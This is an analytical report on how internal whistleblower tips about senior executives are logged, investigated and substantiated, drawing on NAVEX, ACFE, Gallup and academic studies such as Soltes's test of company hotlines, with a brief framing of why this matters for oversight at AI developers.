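# Whether hotline tips about senior executives are investigated and substantiated, and what the evidence implies for AI developers

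## How an internal report is handled and what is counted at each step

Internal reporting means telling someone inside an organisation about misconduct there. Most large companies keep formal channels for it, and the best known is the hotline, which takes reports by phone, web form or email and is often run by an outside vendor. An employee who tells a compliance officer in person about a faked invoice has also made an internal report. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from 2025, at 4,052 organisations with some 77 million employees. NAVEX sells reporting software and compiles the data from its clients' records.

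Nearly all published figures cover reports about people at any level. There is far less evidence on reports about senior executives, meaning the chief executive and the officers who answer directly to the chief executive. The ordinary process is poorly suited to these reports because it relies on someone above the accused being willing to investigate. This matters at a company that develops advanced AI, where a handful of employees may be the only people in a position to notice that the chief executive has misled the board or let a model proceed despite a failed safety test.

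An internal report, or tip, is an allegation of misconduct made to anyone inside the organisation, by any route. The accused is the person the allegation is against. The accused's rank and the reporter's are easy to confuse in survey tables. The accused's rank, not the reporter's, determines who can safely investigate.

### From witness to outcome

An accountant who notices that a plant manager is booking sales before the goods have shipped may say nothing, as some witnesses do. The *reporting rate* is the fraction of people who saw misconduct who then reported it. Measuring it requires a survey of employees, because a company's own log leaves out misconduct that nobody reported. The *detection share* is the fraction of discovered misconduct cases that a tip first revealed. It can be high even when most witnesses stay silent, because it excludes cases that were never discovered.

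*Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides the handling of a report into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding it. It also distinguishes open reports from confidential ones, where the recipient knows the reporter's name and protects it, and from anonymous ones, where the recipient never learns it. Suppose the accountant fills in the web form without giving her name. Her report is then anonymous, as are 55% of reports at the median organisation in NAVEX's data.

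An intake officer then logs the report. Web forms and hotline calls create a record automatically, but conversations, letters and emails are counted only if somebody enters them. In NAVEX's data, organisations that track every channel have a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 at those that track only web and hotline reports. If a finance director raises concerns about the chief executive with a board member over dinner, there may well be no record of it.

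The next step is triage, which ISO defines as a first assessment to categorise a report, take preliminary measures, set its priority and assign it to someone. The likelihood and severity of harm can guide the priority, and ISO counts reputational damage as a harm. When the accused is the chief executive, concern about reputation could lead a company to treat the report as urgent or to try to contain it. NAVEX sorts reports into 24 types and benchmarks each report only by its primary type, so one that alleges both false accounts and bullying appears once, under whichever heading the client thought more serious. About 8% of the reports are questions rather than allegations.

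Someone then decides whether to investigate. The *investigation rate* is the fraction of reports received for which the organisation opened an investigation. ISO defines an investigation as systematic, independent and documented. A phone call to the accused's boss does not meet that standard, and a company that counts such calls will show a higher rate. Closing dates are misleading too. In NAVEX's 2025 data, between 15% and 25% of reports, depending on the category, closed within a day of arriving. NAVEX warns that many of these are referrals, which appear as closed in the system while another department still works on them, so an outsider can't distinguish a referral from a report that was suppressed.

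The *substantiation rate* is the fraction of reports investigated and closed that investigators found wholly or partly true. NAVEX's version divides the substantiated and partly substantiated allegations by the sum of those and the unsubstantiated ones, leaving out every case that closed for "insufficient information". If 100 investigations confirm 30 allegations, refute 40 and close 30 for insufficient information, the formula gives 30/70, or 43%, although only 30 of the 100 confirmed anything. Anonymous reports seem prone to close for insufficient information when the investigator has a further question, since at the median organisation the reporter returns to the system for only 31% of them. Reports about an executive who controls the records, or whose own staff are the only witnesses, could close for the same reason, and this would not necessarily change the published rate.

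After substantiating a report, the organisation may or may not act on it. NAVEX sorts substantiated reports into seven outcomes, including training, discipline and dismissal. "No action" made up 13.7% of outcomes in 2025. These figures cover only substantiated reports, so they leave out wrongdoers whom nobody investigated.

The accountant may be punished for reporting. The *retaliation rate* is the fraction of people who reported and say they were punished for it. It differs from the share of reports that allege retaliation, which was 1.2% in NAVEX's 2025 data. People who were punished are generally counted in that share only if they trust the same employer enough to report again.

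### Who receives reports, and why the chief executive is a hard case

ACFE and The IIA's *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* describes a survey that these professional bodies, for fraud examiners and internal auditors respectively, ran among their members in December 2022 and January 2023. About 1,200 respondents worked at organisations with a hotline programme. They could name more than one overseer, and 42% named internal audit, 36% compliance, 36% the audit committee (the independent directors who oversee a company's accounts), 27% the legal department and 27% human resources. The chief executive and the full board each had an oversight role in 14% of programmes.

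Most of these arrangements are adequate for a tip about a plant manager, whom the compliance officer has no particular reason to fear. But when a tip accuses the chief executive, the heads of compliance, legal and human resources commonly have their pay set by the accused, which makes it hard for any of them to meet ISO's requirement that an investigation be independent.

A Canadian fraud examiner told ACFE and The IIA that the compliance officer who reports to the chief executive frequently also judges whether a complaint has merit, so a complaint can be dropped without the board hearing of it. A US internal auditor wrote approvingly of a working group that assigns investigations and reviews the hotline's statistics with the chief executive every quarter. This is sensible for ordinary reports, but in a small company the quarterly review could tip off a chief executive who is the subject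 of a report. These are two people's accounts and don't show how often such problems occur, but they describe ordinary reporting lines that could compromise a report about the chief executive even if the compliance officer acts in good faith.

The obvious remedy is a reporting channel that goes around management. The voluntary ISO guideline recommends at least one channel to an authority outside the normal management hierarchy, according to Safecall's *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards*, a hotline vendor's summary. Such a channel helps only if people use it, and Lipman argues in *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee* that hotlines have mostly failed to get managers to bypass the chief executive or the finance chief. Those managers are often the people best placed to know what a chief executive has done, so their silence would matter more than most people's.

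### What US law has required since 2002

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company can list its securities on a US exchange only if every member of its audit committee is an independent director who accepts no consulting or advisory fee from the company. The committee must also set up procedures for the "receipt, retention, and treatment" of complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing, and for employees to raise concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense.

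The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the detailed rule with accused managers in mind. It explained in the Federal Register (2003) that management may lack the incentive to report its own questionable practices, and that employees may hold back for fear of reprisal. Funding matters for a similar reason, since a committee that needed management's consent to pay an outside investigator could have to ask the accused manager to approve the money.

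However, the duty covers only complaints about accounting and auditing, and few tips concern either. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 US public companies and found that 0.7% raised accounting or financial concerns. NAVEX's share for 2025, across organisations of every kind, is 2.3%. A complaint that a chief executive harasses staff or conceals a safety problem falls outside the provision unless it also involves accounting or auditing.

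The law also specifies little about what happens after receipt. The SEC declined to mandate specific procedures and let each audit committee choose ones that suited its company. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the Act nor the rules address what a committee must do with a complaint. The same section of the U.S. Code does require a sequence of steps when an outside auditor finds signs of an illegal act, but an employee's tip does not trigger them. The auditor must determine whether an illegal act probably occurred and, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, make sure that the audit committee knows. If the act is material and the company fails to remedy it, and the auditor formally reports that failure to the board, the company has one business day to notify the SEC.

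The rule does not apply to companies with no listed securities. The SEC confirmed that this includes those whose shares trade publicly through over-the-counter quotation systems.

Prosecutors also put some pressure on companies. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they weigh how adequate and effective a company's compliance programme was, both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges. An earlier version, quoted by JD Supra, includes the questions of how the company determines which complaints merit further investigation and who chooses the investigator. Those are the right questions for a tip about a chief executive, but prosecutors ask them late, when the company is already under criminal investigation.

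### A worked example

The decision to investigate a tip gets less attention than the finding, but it deserves more. Suppose a company receives 100 tips about line managers and 100 about executives.

| | Tips about line managers | Tips about executives |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated | 80 | 20 |
| Substantiated | 36 | 9 |
| Investigation rate | 80% | 20% |
| Substantiation rate | 45% | 45% |
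| Substantiated share of all reports | 36% | 9% |

An annual report that gave only the substantiation rate would show no difference, even though the *substantiated share of all reports* (the investigation rate multiplied by the substantiation rate) differs by a factor of four.

How many valid tips the company missed depends on which ones officers dropped without investigation. If officers dropped executive tips without regard to merit, investigators would have substantiated about 45% of the 80 dropped, or 36 tips. If officers dropped only groundless tips, the company missed nothing. The 45% rate is consistent with either case, but comparing it with the rate for managers provides a partial check. Heavy screening on merit should leave stronger executive tips to investigate and so raise their substantiation rate above the managers' rate. Equal rates despite heavier screening of executive tips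 therefore suggest that officers did not screen on merit, but only if the two sets of tips were about equally sound to begin with and equally easy to prove, and neither condition is safe to assume.

A higher rate would also be inconclusive. If the company had investigated only the ten best-documented executive tips and substantiated eight, it could report an 80% substantiation rate for executives even though only 8% of all executive tips led to a finding.

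The gap widens further if witnesses are less likely to report executives than line managers. Suppose each incident has one witness, and half of those who see a line manager's misconduct report it, compared with a quarter of those who see an executive's. The 100 tips about each group then represent 200 incidents among managers and 400 among executives. The share of incidents that lead to a finding is 18% for managers (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.45) and 2.25% for executives (0.25 × 0.2 × 0.45).

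With real data, multiplying the rates gives a rougher result because they seldom come from the same set of reports. NAVEX calculates most of its benchmarks separately for each organisation, excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports a year, and publishes the midpoint. Multiplying that midpoint by an investigation rate from another study gives an estimate at best. Many companies could not do the calculation with their own data. In a survey of executives and directors by ACFE and The IIA, 47% said that their programme tracks the percentage of complaints "substantiated or investigated". The survey offered the two as a single option, so the 47% may include companies that know only one of them.

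### Which steps each kind of source covers

In examiner surveys, such as the ACFE's *Report to the Nations*, fraud investigators describe cases they have worked on. The surveys show the share of cases detected by each method, the culprit's position and the penalty, but they don't cover tips that nobody pursued.

Vendor databases like NAVEX's track reports from intake to outcome, but they omit what witnesses never reported. They also provide little information about the rank of the accused. NAVEX breaks down conflict-of-interest disclosures by whether an executive, a manager or an ordinary employee filed them, but publishes no such breakdown for people accused in reports. Stubben and Welch used the same vendor's records. Their data included a field for whether management was allegedly involved, but no names and none of the reporters' free text.

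Employee surveys, such as the National Business Ethics Survey, cover who saw misconduct, who reported it and who suffered for reporting it. But employees mostly can't see the step after a report, when the company decides whether to investigate.

In field and laboratory experiments, researchers change one feature of a report or workplace and observe how people respond. This lets them isolate a cause at a single step, usually the decision to report or the first reply.

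Inspectors' statistics come from watchdog offices inside government, some of which publish separate figures for complaints, investigations and findings against senior officials. These figures are the nearest thing to a full record for accused people of high rank, but the accused are public servants, and the inspectors do not work for a company's chief executive.

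## How much misconduct tips uncover, and how much of it involves executives

The most widely quoted figures on how misconduct comes to light cover only fraud. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks the investigators it certifies about cases of occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with combined losses of more than $3.4 billion. Theft or misuse of assets occurred in 90% of the cases, corruption in 45% and false financial statements in 6%. Harassment and safety violations are outside this definition, so the results may not apply to tips about them.

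Tips first revealed 43% of the cases. Internal audit came next at 15%, then management review at 13%, while outside auditors found no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21%, vendors 11% and anonymous sources 14%. This suggests that employees' tips exposed about 24% of the cases (55% of 43%), or somewhat more if some anonymous sources were also employees.

Losses and durations rose steeply with the culprit's rank:

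| Culprit's position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median months before detection | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 | $20,700 |

A typical fraud by an owner or executive cost 9.5 times as much as one by an employee: it lasted 2.9 times as long and took money 3.3 times as fast. Even if companies caught executives as quickly as they catch employees, executives' frauds would still cost about three times as much.

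ACFE's "owner/executive" category is much broader than senior executives. It covers both the finance chief of a multinational and the owner of a small firm, such as a restaurant owner who skims from the till to cheat a business partner. Small firms account for a disproportionate number of these cases. In ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2018), owners and executives committed 29% of the frauds at organisations with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 16% at larger ones.

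The 16% share also varies over time. It was higher in earlier editions, at 19% in 2018, 20% in ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* and 23% in ACFE's *Report to the Nations 2022*. Over those three editions, the median loss from owners' and executives' frauds fell from $850,000 to $600,000 and then to $337,000, before rising to $475,000 in 2026. The median for employees stayed between $50,000 and $60,000 throughout. The drop from 23% to 16% would be too large to be chance if the cases were random samples of about 2,000, but they are not, and the change may only reflect which examiners answered.

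### What the examiner survey leaves out

ACFE ran the survey online from July to September 2025. It asked each examiner to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024, and it could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. A case counted only if the culprit had defrauded their own organisation, the investigation fell within that period and was complete, and the examiner was reasonably sure who had done it.

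These rules make sense for a study of how fraud works, but they also exclude tips that nobody pursued. If a company ignored nine tips about its finance chief and acted on the tenth, the nine would not be counted in the 43%, and if it ignored all ten, the company would not appear in the survey.

The data also omit undiscovered fraud, which affects both the counts and the durations. A fraud that ran for ten years and was never discovered has no detection date, so it can't raise the median. If executives escape detection more often than employees do, the true gap in duration is wider than the reported one (23 months for executives, 8 for employees).

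Asking for the largest case has the opposite effect on executives' share. In the 2026 survey, each examiner could submit only one case, though 29% had investigated more than 20 in the past two years. Executives' frauds tend to be the largest, so they are more likely to be submitted. The 16% therefore probably overstates executives' share of the frauds that examiners investigate, but it could still understate their share of all fraud if enough executive fraud stays hidden.

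The survey may also underrepresent the most senior culprits because of who answers it. About 59% of respondents were in-house examiners, who work for the organisation they investigate. A board with doubts about its chief executive has good reason to hire an outside firm instead, but only 22% of respondents worked for such firms. ACFE publishes nothing that would show the size of any such effect.

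### Whether hotlines find fraud sooner

Organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000 in the 2026 survey, compared with $150,000 at those without one. They also found the fraud sooner, after a median of 11 or 12 months, compared with 17 months at those without one. The 11-month figure comes from ACFE's summary of reporting mechanisms, and the 12-month figure from its later comparison of anti-fraud controls.

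These are correlations, and hotlines may not account for the whole difference. ACFE compared 18 controls in the same way, and all 18 were associated with lower losses. Organisations with a code of conduct had a median loss 50% lower than those without, a bigger gap than the 33% for hotlines. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Organisations that write one probably also monitor their money more closely, and the same could be true of those that set up hotlines.

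Differences in tips between organisations with and without hotlines may also largely reflect organisation size. The 2018 edition reported that tips revealed 46% of frauds at organisations with hotlines and 30% at those without. The split by size was nearly identical, at 44% for larger organisations and 29% for small ones. Larger organisations are much more likely to have hotlines. In 2026, 85% of victim organisations with at least 100 employees had one, compared with 24% of smaller ones.

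ACFE's claim about training is even weaker. ACFE concludes that employees were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip if their organisation offered fraud training, because 71% of the employees who tipped had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so we would expect a figure close to 71% even if training had no effect.

### How executives' frauds come to light

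The 2026 edition reports detection methods and culprits' ranks separately, without combining them. An older edition, ACFE's *Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud & Abuse* (2006), does combine them for US cases:

| How the fraud came to light | All cases | Cases by owners or executives |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 34.2% | 48.0% |
| Accident | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| Internal audit | 20.2% | 16.2% |
| Internal controls | 19.2% | 8.8% |
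| External audit | 12.0% | 21.6% |
| Police | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Examiners could name more than one method, so each column adds up to more than 100%. The "all cases" column includes the executives' cases, so the difference between executives and everyone else is larger than the table shows.

Tips uncovered a larger share of frauds by executives than of frauds by other people, while the company's own controls uncovered less than half as large a share. ACFE attributes this to executives' ability to override controls. A partial breakdown in the 2018 edition is consistent with this pattern. Outside auditors or police detected one in eight frauds by owners and executives, compared with one in 25 frauds by other people.

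Tips can account for a larger share of detected fraud because other methods detect less of it, so the 48% doesn't show that staff are willing to report their bosses. Suppose that tips expose 30 out of 100 frauds by employees and controls expose another 30. Tips then account for half of the discovered cases. If tips expose only 20 out of 100 frauds by executives and controls expose five, tips account for 80% of the discovered cases, even though fewer people reported fraud and 75 of the frauds remain undiscovered.

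### Fraud by management at large US companies

Only a quarter of the cases in ACFE's 2026 survey came from publicly traded companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied large publicly traded companies. They started from 2,171 class actions that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. They reasoned that a serious fraud would rarely surface without a suit, because lawyers sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price.

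Removing frivolous suits was harder. Restricting the sample to US companies with at least $750 million in assets left 501 cases. Dyck and colleagues then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million, and several special types of case, including those in which outside agents rather than management had started the fraud. Finally, they dropped 14 cases in which the company seemed to have settled only to avoid bad publicity. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. The frauds remain alleged because every case settled before a verdict, usually without an admission of wrongdoing.

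Because the filters kept frauds that management had started, this sample is much closer to misconduct by senior executives than ACFE's is. The study also assigns credit carefully. The economists read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who had started the exposure, and it was often not the person the press had celebrated. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the media called the Enron whistleblower. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the exposure they had identified.

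Some of the 216 frauds came out through the company's own governance, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues excluded those and identified who exposed the other 152. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%. As a share of all 216 cases, the employees' figure would be about 12%. A draft with the same title by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) put the employees' share at 19%, which is why both 17% and 19% appear in other people's work.

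These numbers are lower than the roughly 24% that employees' tips account for in ACFE's survey, but the two studies count different things. ACFE can count a fraud that ends in a quiet dismissal after a tip to a supervisor, while Dyck and colleagues can't, because their data include only frauds that became public. They acknowledge that companies may stop many frauds early without anyone outside finding out. They also warn that an employee may have secretly tipped off whoever got the credit, which would make the employees' share too low.

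Financial rewards seem to have made employees considerably more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can collect between 15% and 30% of what it recovers, and such claims are especially common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere, a difference that remained after controlling for other industry characteristics. If a reward can lead that many more employees to come forward, there are probably many in other industries who know about a fraud and keep quiet. They have reason to, since 82% of the employees named in these cases said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their duties significantly changed.

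Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees who speak up affected who exposed fraud. The share of frauds that auditors exposed did rise, from 6% to 24%, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, around the time that a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud.

Like ACFE's survey, this study covers only detected fraud. The same economists later estimated that about 15% of large listed US companies engaged in fraud between 1996 and 2004, at an expected cost of $380 billion a year. That estimate depends on assumptions about undetected cases, so it is far less certain than the count of known ones.

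### How many witnesses report what they know

Both studies include only frauds that somebody discovered, so estimates of how often employees report misconduct have to come from employee surveys. Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved* describes a nationally representative Gallup survey of 21,543 US employees, conducted in May 2024. In the previous year, 23% had seen or had first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour by colleagues or their manager. Of those, 43% said they had reported it, either directly to someone in the organisation or through an anonymous tip.

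When explaining their silence, 22% said they thought nobody would act, 20% feared retaliation, and 9% had reported something before and regretted it. Anonymity may reassure people who fear for their jobs, but it does nothing about the belief that the company will ignore a report, which was about as common.

Gallup's figures imply that about 10% of all employees reported something within a year (23% × 43%). Even among NAVEX clients that track every channel, the median logged only about a quarter as many. The two populations differ, and Gallup's definition of unethical behaviour ranges from disparaging a coworker to securities fraud, but a fourfold gap is hard to explain unless most reports are never logged. Half of those in Gallup's survey who had reported something went to their manager first, and many of those conversations probably went unrecorded.

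The habit of reporting to a direct supervisor is a serious obstacle when a senior executive is accused of misconduct, because the witnesses are likely to include people who report directly to that executive. In ACFE's 2026 data, direct supervisors were also the most common choice (32%) among people who reported a fraud without using a formal channel.

Rank also affects who reports. In Gallup's survey, 55% of leaders and managers who knew of unethical behaviour reported it, compared with 39% of other employees. Their willingness to report matters for executive misconduct, which is mostly visible to other senior people. But the 55% covers reports about anyone, and a manager who readily reports a subordinate may be much slower to report the chief executive, as Lipman's remark about hotlines suggests.

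Gallup did not split its results by the rank of the accused, so the 43% can't be used as the reporting rate for executives. Even with such a split, the effect of rank would be hard to isolate, because executives commit different kinds of misconduct in front of different witnesses. An experiment could isolate it by showing everyone the same evidence of the same offence and telling half that the culprit is a colleague and half that it is the chief executive. Any difference in willingness to report would then be due to the culprit's power. The real effect could well be larger, however, because nobody's career is at risk in a study.

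### Why executives' frauds last longer

Executives' frauds might last 23 months because fewer people report them, or because executives hide them better. A rough calculation can separate these explanations. Dividing a method's share of cases by their median duration gives the approximate pace at which that method exposes fraud. In the 2006 data, tips exposed 48.0% of executives' cases and 34.2% of all cases. The 2026 median durations were 23 months for owners and executives and 12 months for all cases. Dividing the 2006 shares by these durations suggests that tips exposed executives' frauds at about three quarters (73%) of the usual pace.

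The same calculation gives 24% for internal controls and 94% for external audit. Outside auditors therefore found executives' frauds about as fast as anyone else's, while the company's own controls found them about a quarter as fast. With the durations from 2018 (16 months for all cases and 24 for owners and executives), the results are 94% for tips, 31% for internal controls and 120% for external audit.

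The result for internal controls holds regardless of that choice. It supports the explanation that executives hide fraud better, at least from the systems they oversee. The result for tips depends on the choice and could mean a moderate drop in reporting or almost none. The calculation also combines shares from US cases in 2006 with durations from later, global samples, and it assumes that the chance of discovery stays constant over time. It leaves out frauds that nobody found. If executives commit a larger share of those than of the discovered frauds, all these percentages are too high.

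More people also know about the typical executive's fraud, so even if tips about executives came at a nearly normal pace, each witness would probably be less likely to report than a witness to an employee's fraud. In the 2018 edition, about two thirds of frauds by owners and executives involved accomplices, compared with fewer than half of other frauds.

Other details in the same edition also suggest that witnesses kept quiet. In 3% of all cases, the perpetrator made no attempt at concealment, and every one of those perpetrators was an owner or executive. Since owners and executives committed 19% of the frauds overall, they made no attempt to hide roughly one in six of their own. ACFE doesn't say how long those frauds lasted, but concealment can't explain why any of them lasted a long time. Examiners also noted bullying or intimidation in 41% of the cases involving owners and executives,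 which would give witnesses a reason to keep quiet.

The 2026 survey does not clearly support ACFE's explanation of how executives hide fraud. Examiners named the overriding of controls as the main weakness in 19% or 20% of cases at every rank. If overrides were executives' main advantage, that share should be higher for executives. Examiners did blame a poor "tone at the top" more often when owners and executives were the culprits, in 20% of those cases compared with 7% of all cases. That category is vague, but it fits a workplace where people know what is going on and don't expect anyone to stop it.

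The mix of offences probably explains only a small part of the gap in duration between ranks. False financial statements take a median of 24 months to detect, twice the figure for all frauds, and they occurred in 20% of the 2026 cases from executive and upper management departments, compared with 6% overall. But corruption was far more common in those departments, at 66%, and it lasts a median of 12 months, the same as for all frauds. Collusion doesn't seem to explain the gap, since frauds with one, two, and three or more culprits all had a median duration of 12 months.

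Fairly good evidence suggests that executives' frauds escape internal controls, and weaker, indirect evidence suggests that fewer witnesses report them. Both could easily be true. Witnesses may also have reported some of these executives early on to companies that did nothing. ACFE's data could miss such reports. It asks how a fraud first came to light, but an examiner who arrives after an auditor discovers the fraud in month 23 may never learn that someone told the legal department in month eight.

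## Whether companies open an investigation when a tip arrives

If someone did tell the legal department in month eight, the fraud lasted another 15 months because the company failed to investigate, or investigated badly. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the investigation rate is published less often than any other figure on internal reporting.

Employee surveys can't show how often companies investigate tips, because employees who submit them seldom learn the outcome. Soltes (2018) notes in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that companies typically withhold the outcome because of concerns about privacy and lawsuits, even when they fire the culprit. Companies could calculate the investigation rate, but they have little reason to publish it. Prosecutors could use a low rate as evidence of neglect, and without a shared definition of an investigation, a high rate would prove little.

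Vendors' databases come closer to showing whether companies investigate tips. Stubben and Welch could measure how extensively managers reviewed each report and how long the review took. But these measures don't show whether anyone investigated, since a manager can review a complaint about the finance chief by reading it, adding a note and closing the file.

For companies, the closest substitutes for a published rate of how often tips lead to an investigation are a field study in which researchers sent test messages to real hotlines, experiments in which participants judged a report, and a survey in which people who had made reports described what happened afterwards.

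### A test of 250 companies' hotlines

In 2017, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by sending them four inquiries about possible misconduct. He published the results in *Paper Versus Practice* (2020). *The Difficulty of Being Good* is an earlier draft of that paper.

According to the draft, Soltes picked 250 companies at random from 685 US companies in the S&P 500 and S&P 400 midcap indexes. He left out smaller companies partly because several odd messages in a short time would have made them suspicious. He expected this to make hotlines look better than they generally are, since large companies are more likely to have a dedicated compliance department.

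Compliance officers found his first messages too precise and well formatted to pass for real reports, so he rewrote them in a more casual style. He also gave up on phone reports, because the operators' notes varied so much that companies would have received different versions of the same story. Because he used only web forms and email, each inquiry reached between 152 and 164 companies.

Before sending anything, Soltes checked whether the hotlines worked. At 49 companies, a fifth of the sample, he ran into at least one obstacle. Of the 53 obstacles he found, 43 were on the web and only two were dead phone lines. Twenty links led to a vendor's general website instead of the company's own reporting page, and 13 forms were unusable, for example because they required a location but didn't list the right ones. Four email addresses bounced. One company accepted anonymous emails only from its employees'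 work accounts. At another, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

Sixteen of the 53 obstacles were of kinds that Soltes classed as breaking the channel. The others would only have slowed a reporter down, though a frightened witness might give up after one attempt. The true share of companies with obstacles is probably higher than a fifth, because Soltes couldn't test 19 companies, including some that kept their hotline details behind a staff login. He thinks it plausible that many of the faulty channels once worked and then fell into disrepair, so the obstacles are not good evidence that companies meant to block reports.

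### How many inquiries got a reply

Soltes counted an inquiry as unanswered if the company closed it without responding or sent nothing within two weeks except an automated message. By that measure, 64 of the 638 inquiries (10%) went unanswered:

| Subject of the inquiry | Most senior employee implicated | Companies contacted | Unanswered | Mean days to first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending a car park to a city councillor who votes on zoning (bribery) | The reporter | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 |
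| Holding back invoices until the next quarter (financial manipulation) | The reporter's supervisor | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| An employee at a neo-Nazi rally (harassment) | A co-worker | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 |
| Giving accounts to staff who drink with clients (religious discrimination) | The reporter's supervisor | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 |

The small differences in the share of inquiries that went unanswered could be due to chance, but companies replied about a day sooner to the inquiry about an invoice than to those about bribery and discrimination.

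In the draft's abstract, Soltes concluded that claims that companies routinely disregard allegations were overstated. The published abstract omits that conclusion and says that about 10% of companies do not respond in a timely manner. The draft's table counts inquiries rather than companies, which matters to someone deciding whether to try again. If a few companies ignored every inquiry, a second attempt to reach them would be useless. If each inquiry had an independent 10% chance of going unanswered, about a third of the companies that received all four would have left at least one unanswered (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%), and a second attempt would usually succeed. Soltes found that a company's characteristics explained little about how it responded, which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

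Soltes's study measures whether companies read and answer messages, so it doesn't show whether they would investigate a tip. Harvard's lawyers worried that false allegations could make the university liable for companies' costs, so Soltes phrased each message as a request for advice about something that might become misconduct. He designed the messages so that a company was unlikely to begin a costly investigation without more information, and when companies asked for more, he didn't respond. Soltes stresses that a company can have a working hotline and a "broken investigative function".

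His example is ADT, a home security company. Its forensic audit manager wrote that the ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but that nobody adequately investigated them before 2014. The hotline received more than seven calls about one theft scheme over two years. The scheme cost ADT over $100,000, and the manager estimated that a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. A test like Soltes's could still have given the hotline a good score during that period if staff had replied politely.

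The content of the replies also varied widely. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more facts, about half approved the loan and half forbade it. One explained at length why a single councillor had little power over zoning, while another said its anti-bribery policy specifically prohibited such a favour. For the invoices, Soltes estimated that replies signed by a named person had an 18% chance of calling the matter serious, compared with 4% for unsigned replies. The signature may not be the cause, but Soltes suspects that individual staff and internal processes matter more than the type of company. If so, a company's response to a tip could depend heavily on which employee opens it.

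### Why the replies say little about tips against executives

None of the four inquiries implicated anyone above the reporter's supervisor. When a web form asked for more detail about the invoices, Soltes answered that nobody in senior management was aware of the problem. He didn't vary the rank of the accused, so any conclusion about executives is an inference from how companies handle much less sensitive messages.

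That inference looks weak given how companies handled the invoice inquiry. One replied, "We spoke to our Corporate CFO regarding your question". Another had consulted a vice president of finance. These were conscientious responses to a question about a supervisor, but if the tip had accused the CFO, the same practice would have alerted the CFO on the first day.

This problem remains when a company outsources its hotline, because its own managers still decide what to do with the reports. Vendors ran more than 90% of the phone hotlines in the sample, but they appear mostly to record reports and pass them on.

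### Anonymous tips and a retracted experiment

A witness who accuses a senior executive has a strong reason to stay anonymous, but anonymity may make the tip less credible to the people who decide whether to investigate.

Hunton and Rose (2011), in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, reported an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members judged the credibility of an allegation of false financial reporting by corporate executives and decided how many resources to devote to investigating it. The allegation came through either an anonymous or a non-anonymous channel, and it posed either a high or a low threat to the committee member's own reputation. The accused were executives in every version, so even a sound version of this experiment would not have shown whether directors treat executives differently from junior staff.

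The journal retracted the paper in 2015, so the results can't be used as evidence, although the paper's conclusion could still be true. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Bentley University, where Hunton had worked, investigated and found compelling evidence that he had fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Hunton had also generated the data for this paper, and he provided nothing to support them when asked. Rose requested the retraction.

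The finding had already spread by then. *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature* (2017) warns of a "second-order effect" on papers that relied on Hunton's retracted work. The finding had also reached practitioners a year before the retraction, when Journal of Accountancy's *Are organizations hindering employee whistleblowing?* (2014) reported that audit committee members found anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to spend money on them.

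The same article cites a second study, which Hunton did not co-write, as having found something similar. In that experiment, Guthrie, Norman and Rose asked several dozen chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and their deputies to evaluate allegations. Their judgments matter because internal audit often oversees the hotline. The study gives some support to the idea that anonymity makes a report seem less credible, but considerably less than two independent experiments would have. It compared anonymous reporters with named ones, so any implication for accused executives is again an inference.

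To counter any such bias, the Journal of Accountancy recommends that internal auditors follow the same steps for every complaint, including a separate decision on whether to investigate. It also suggests giving the audit committee a list of all complaints that doesn't show which were anonymous. This would help directors judge each complaint on its content. However, whoever compiles the list could still leave out or play down a complaint about the chief executive.

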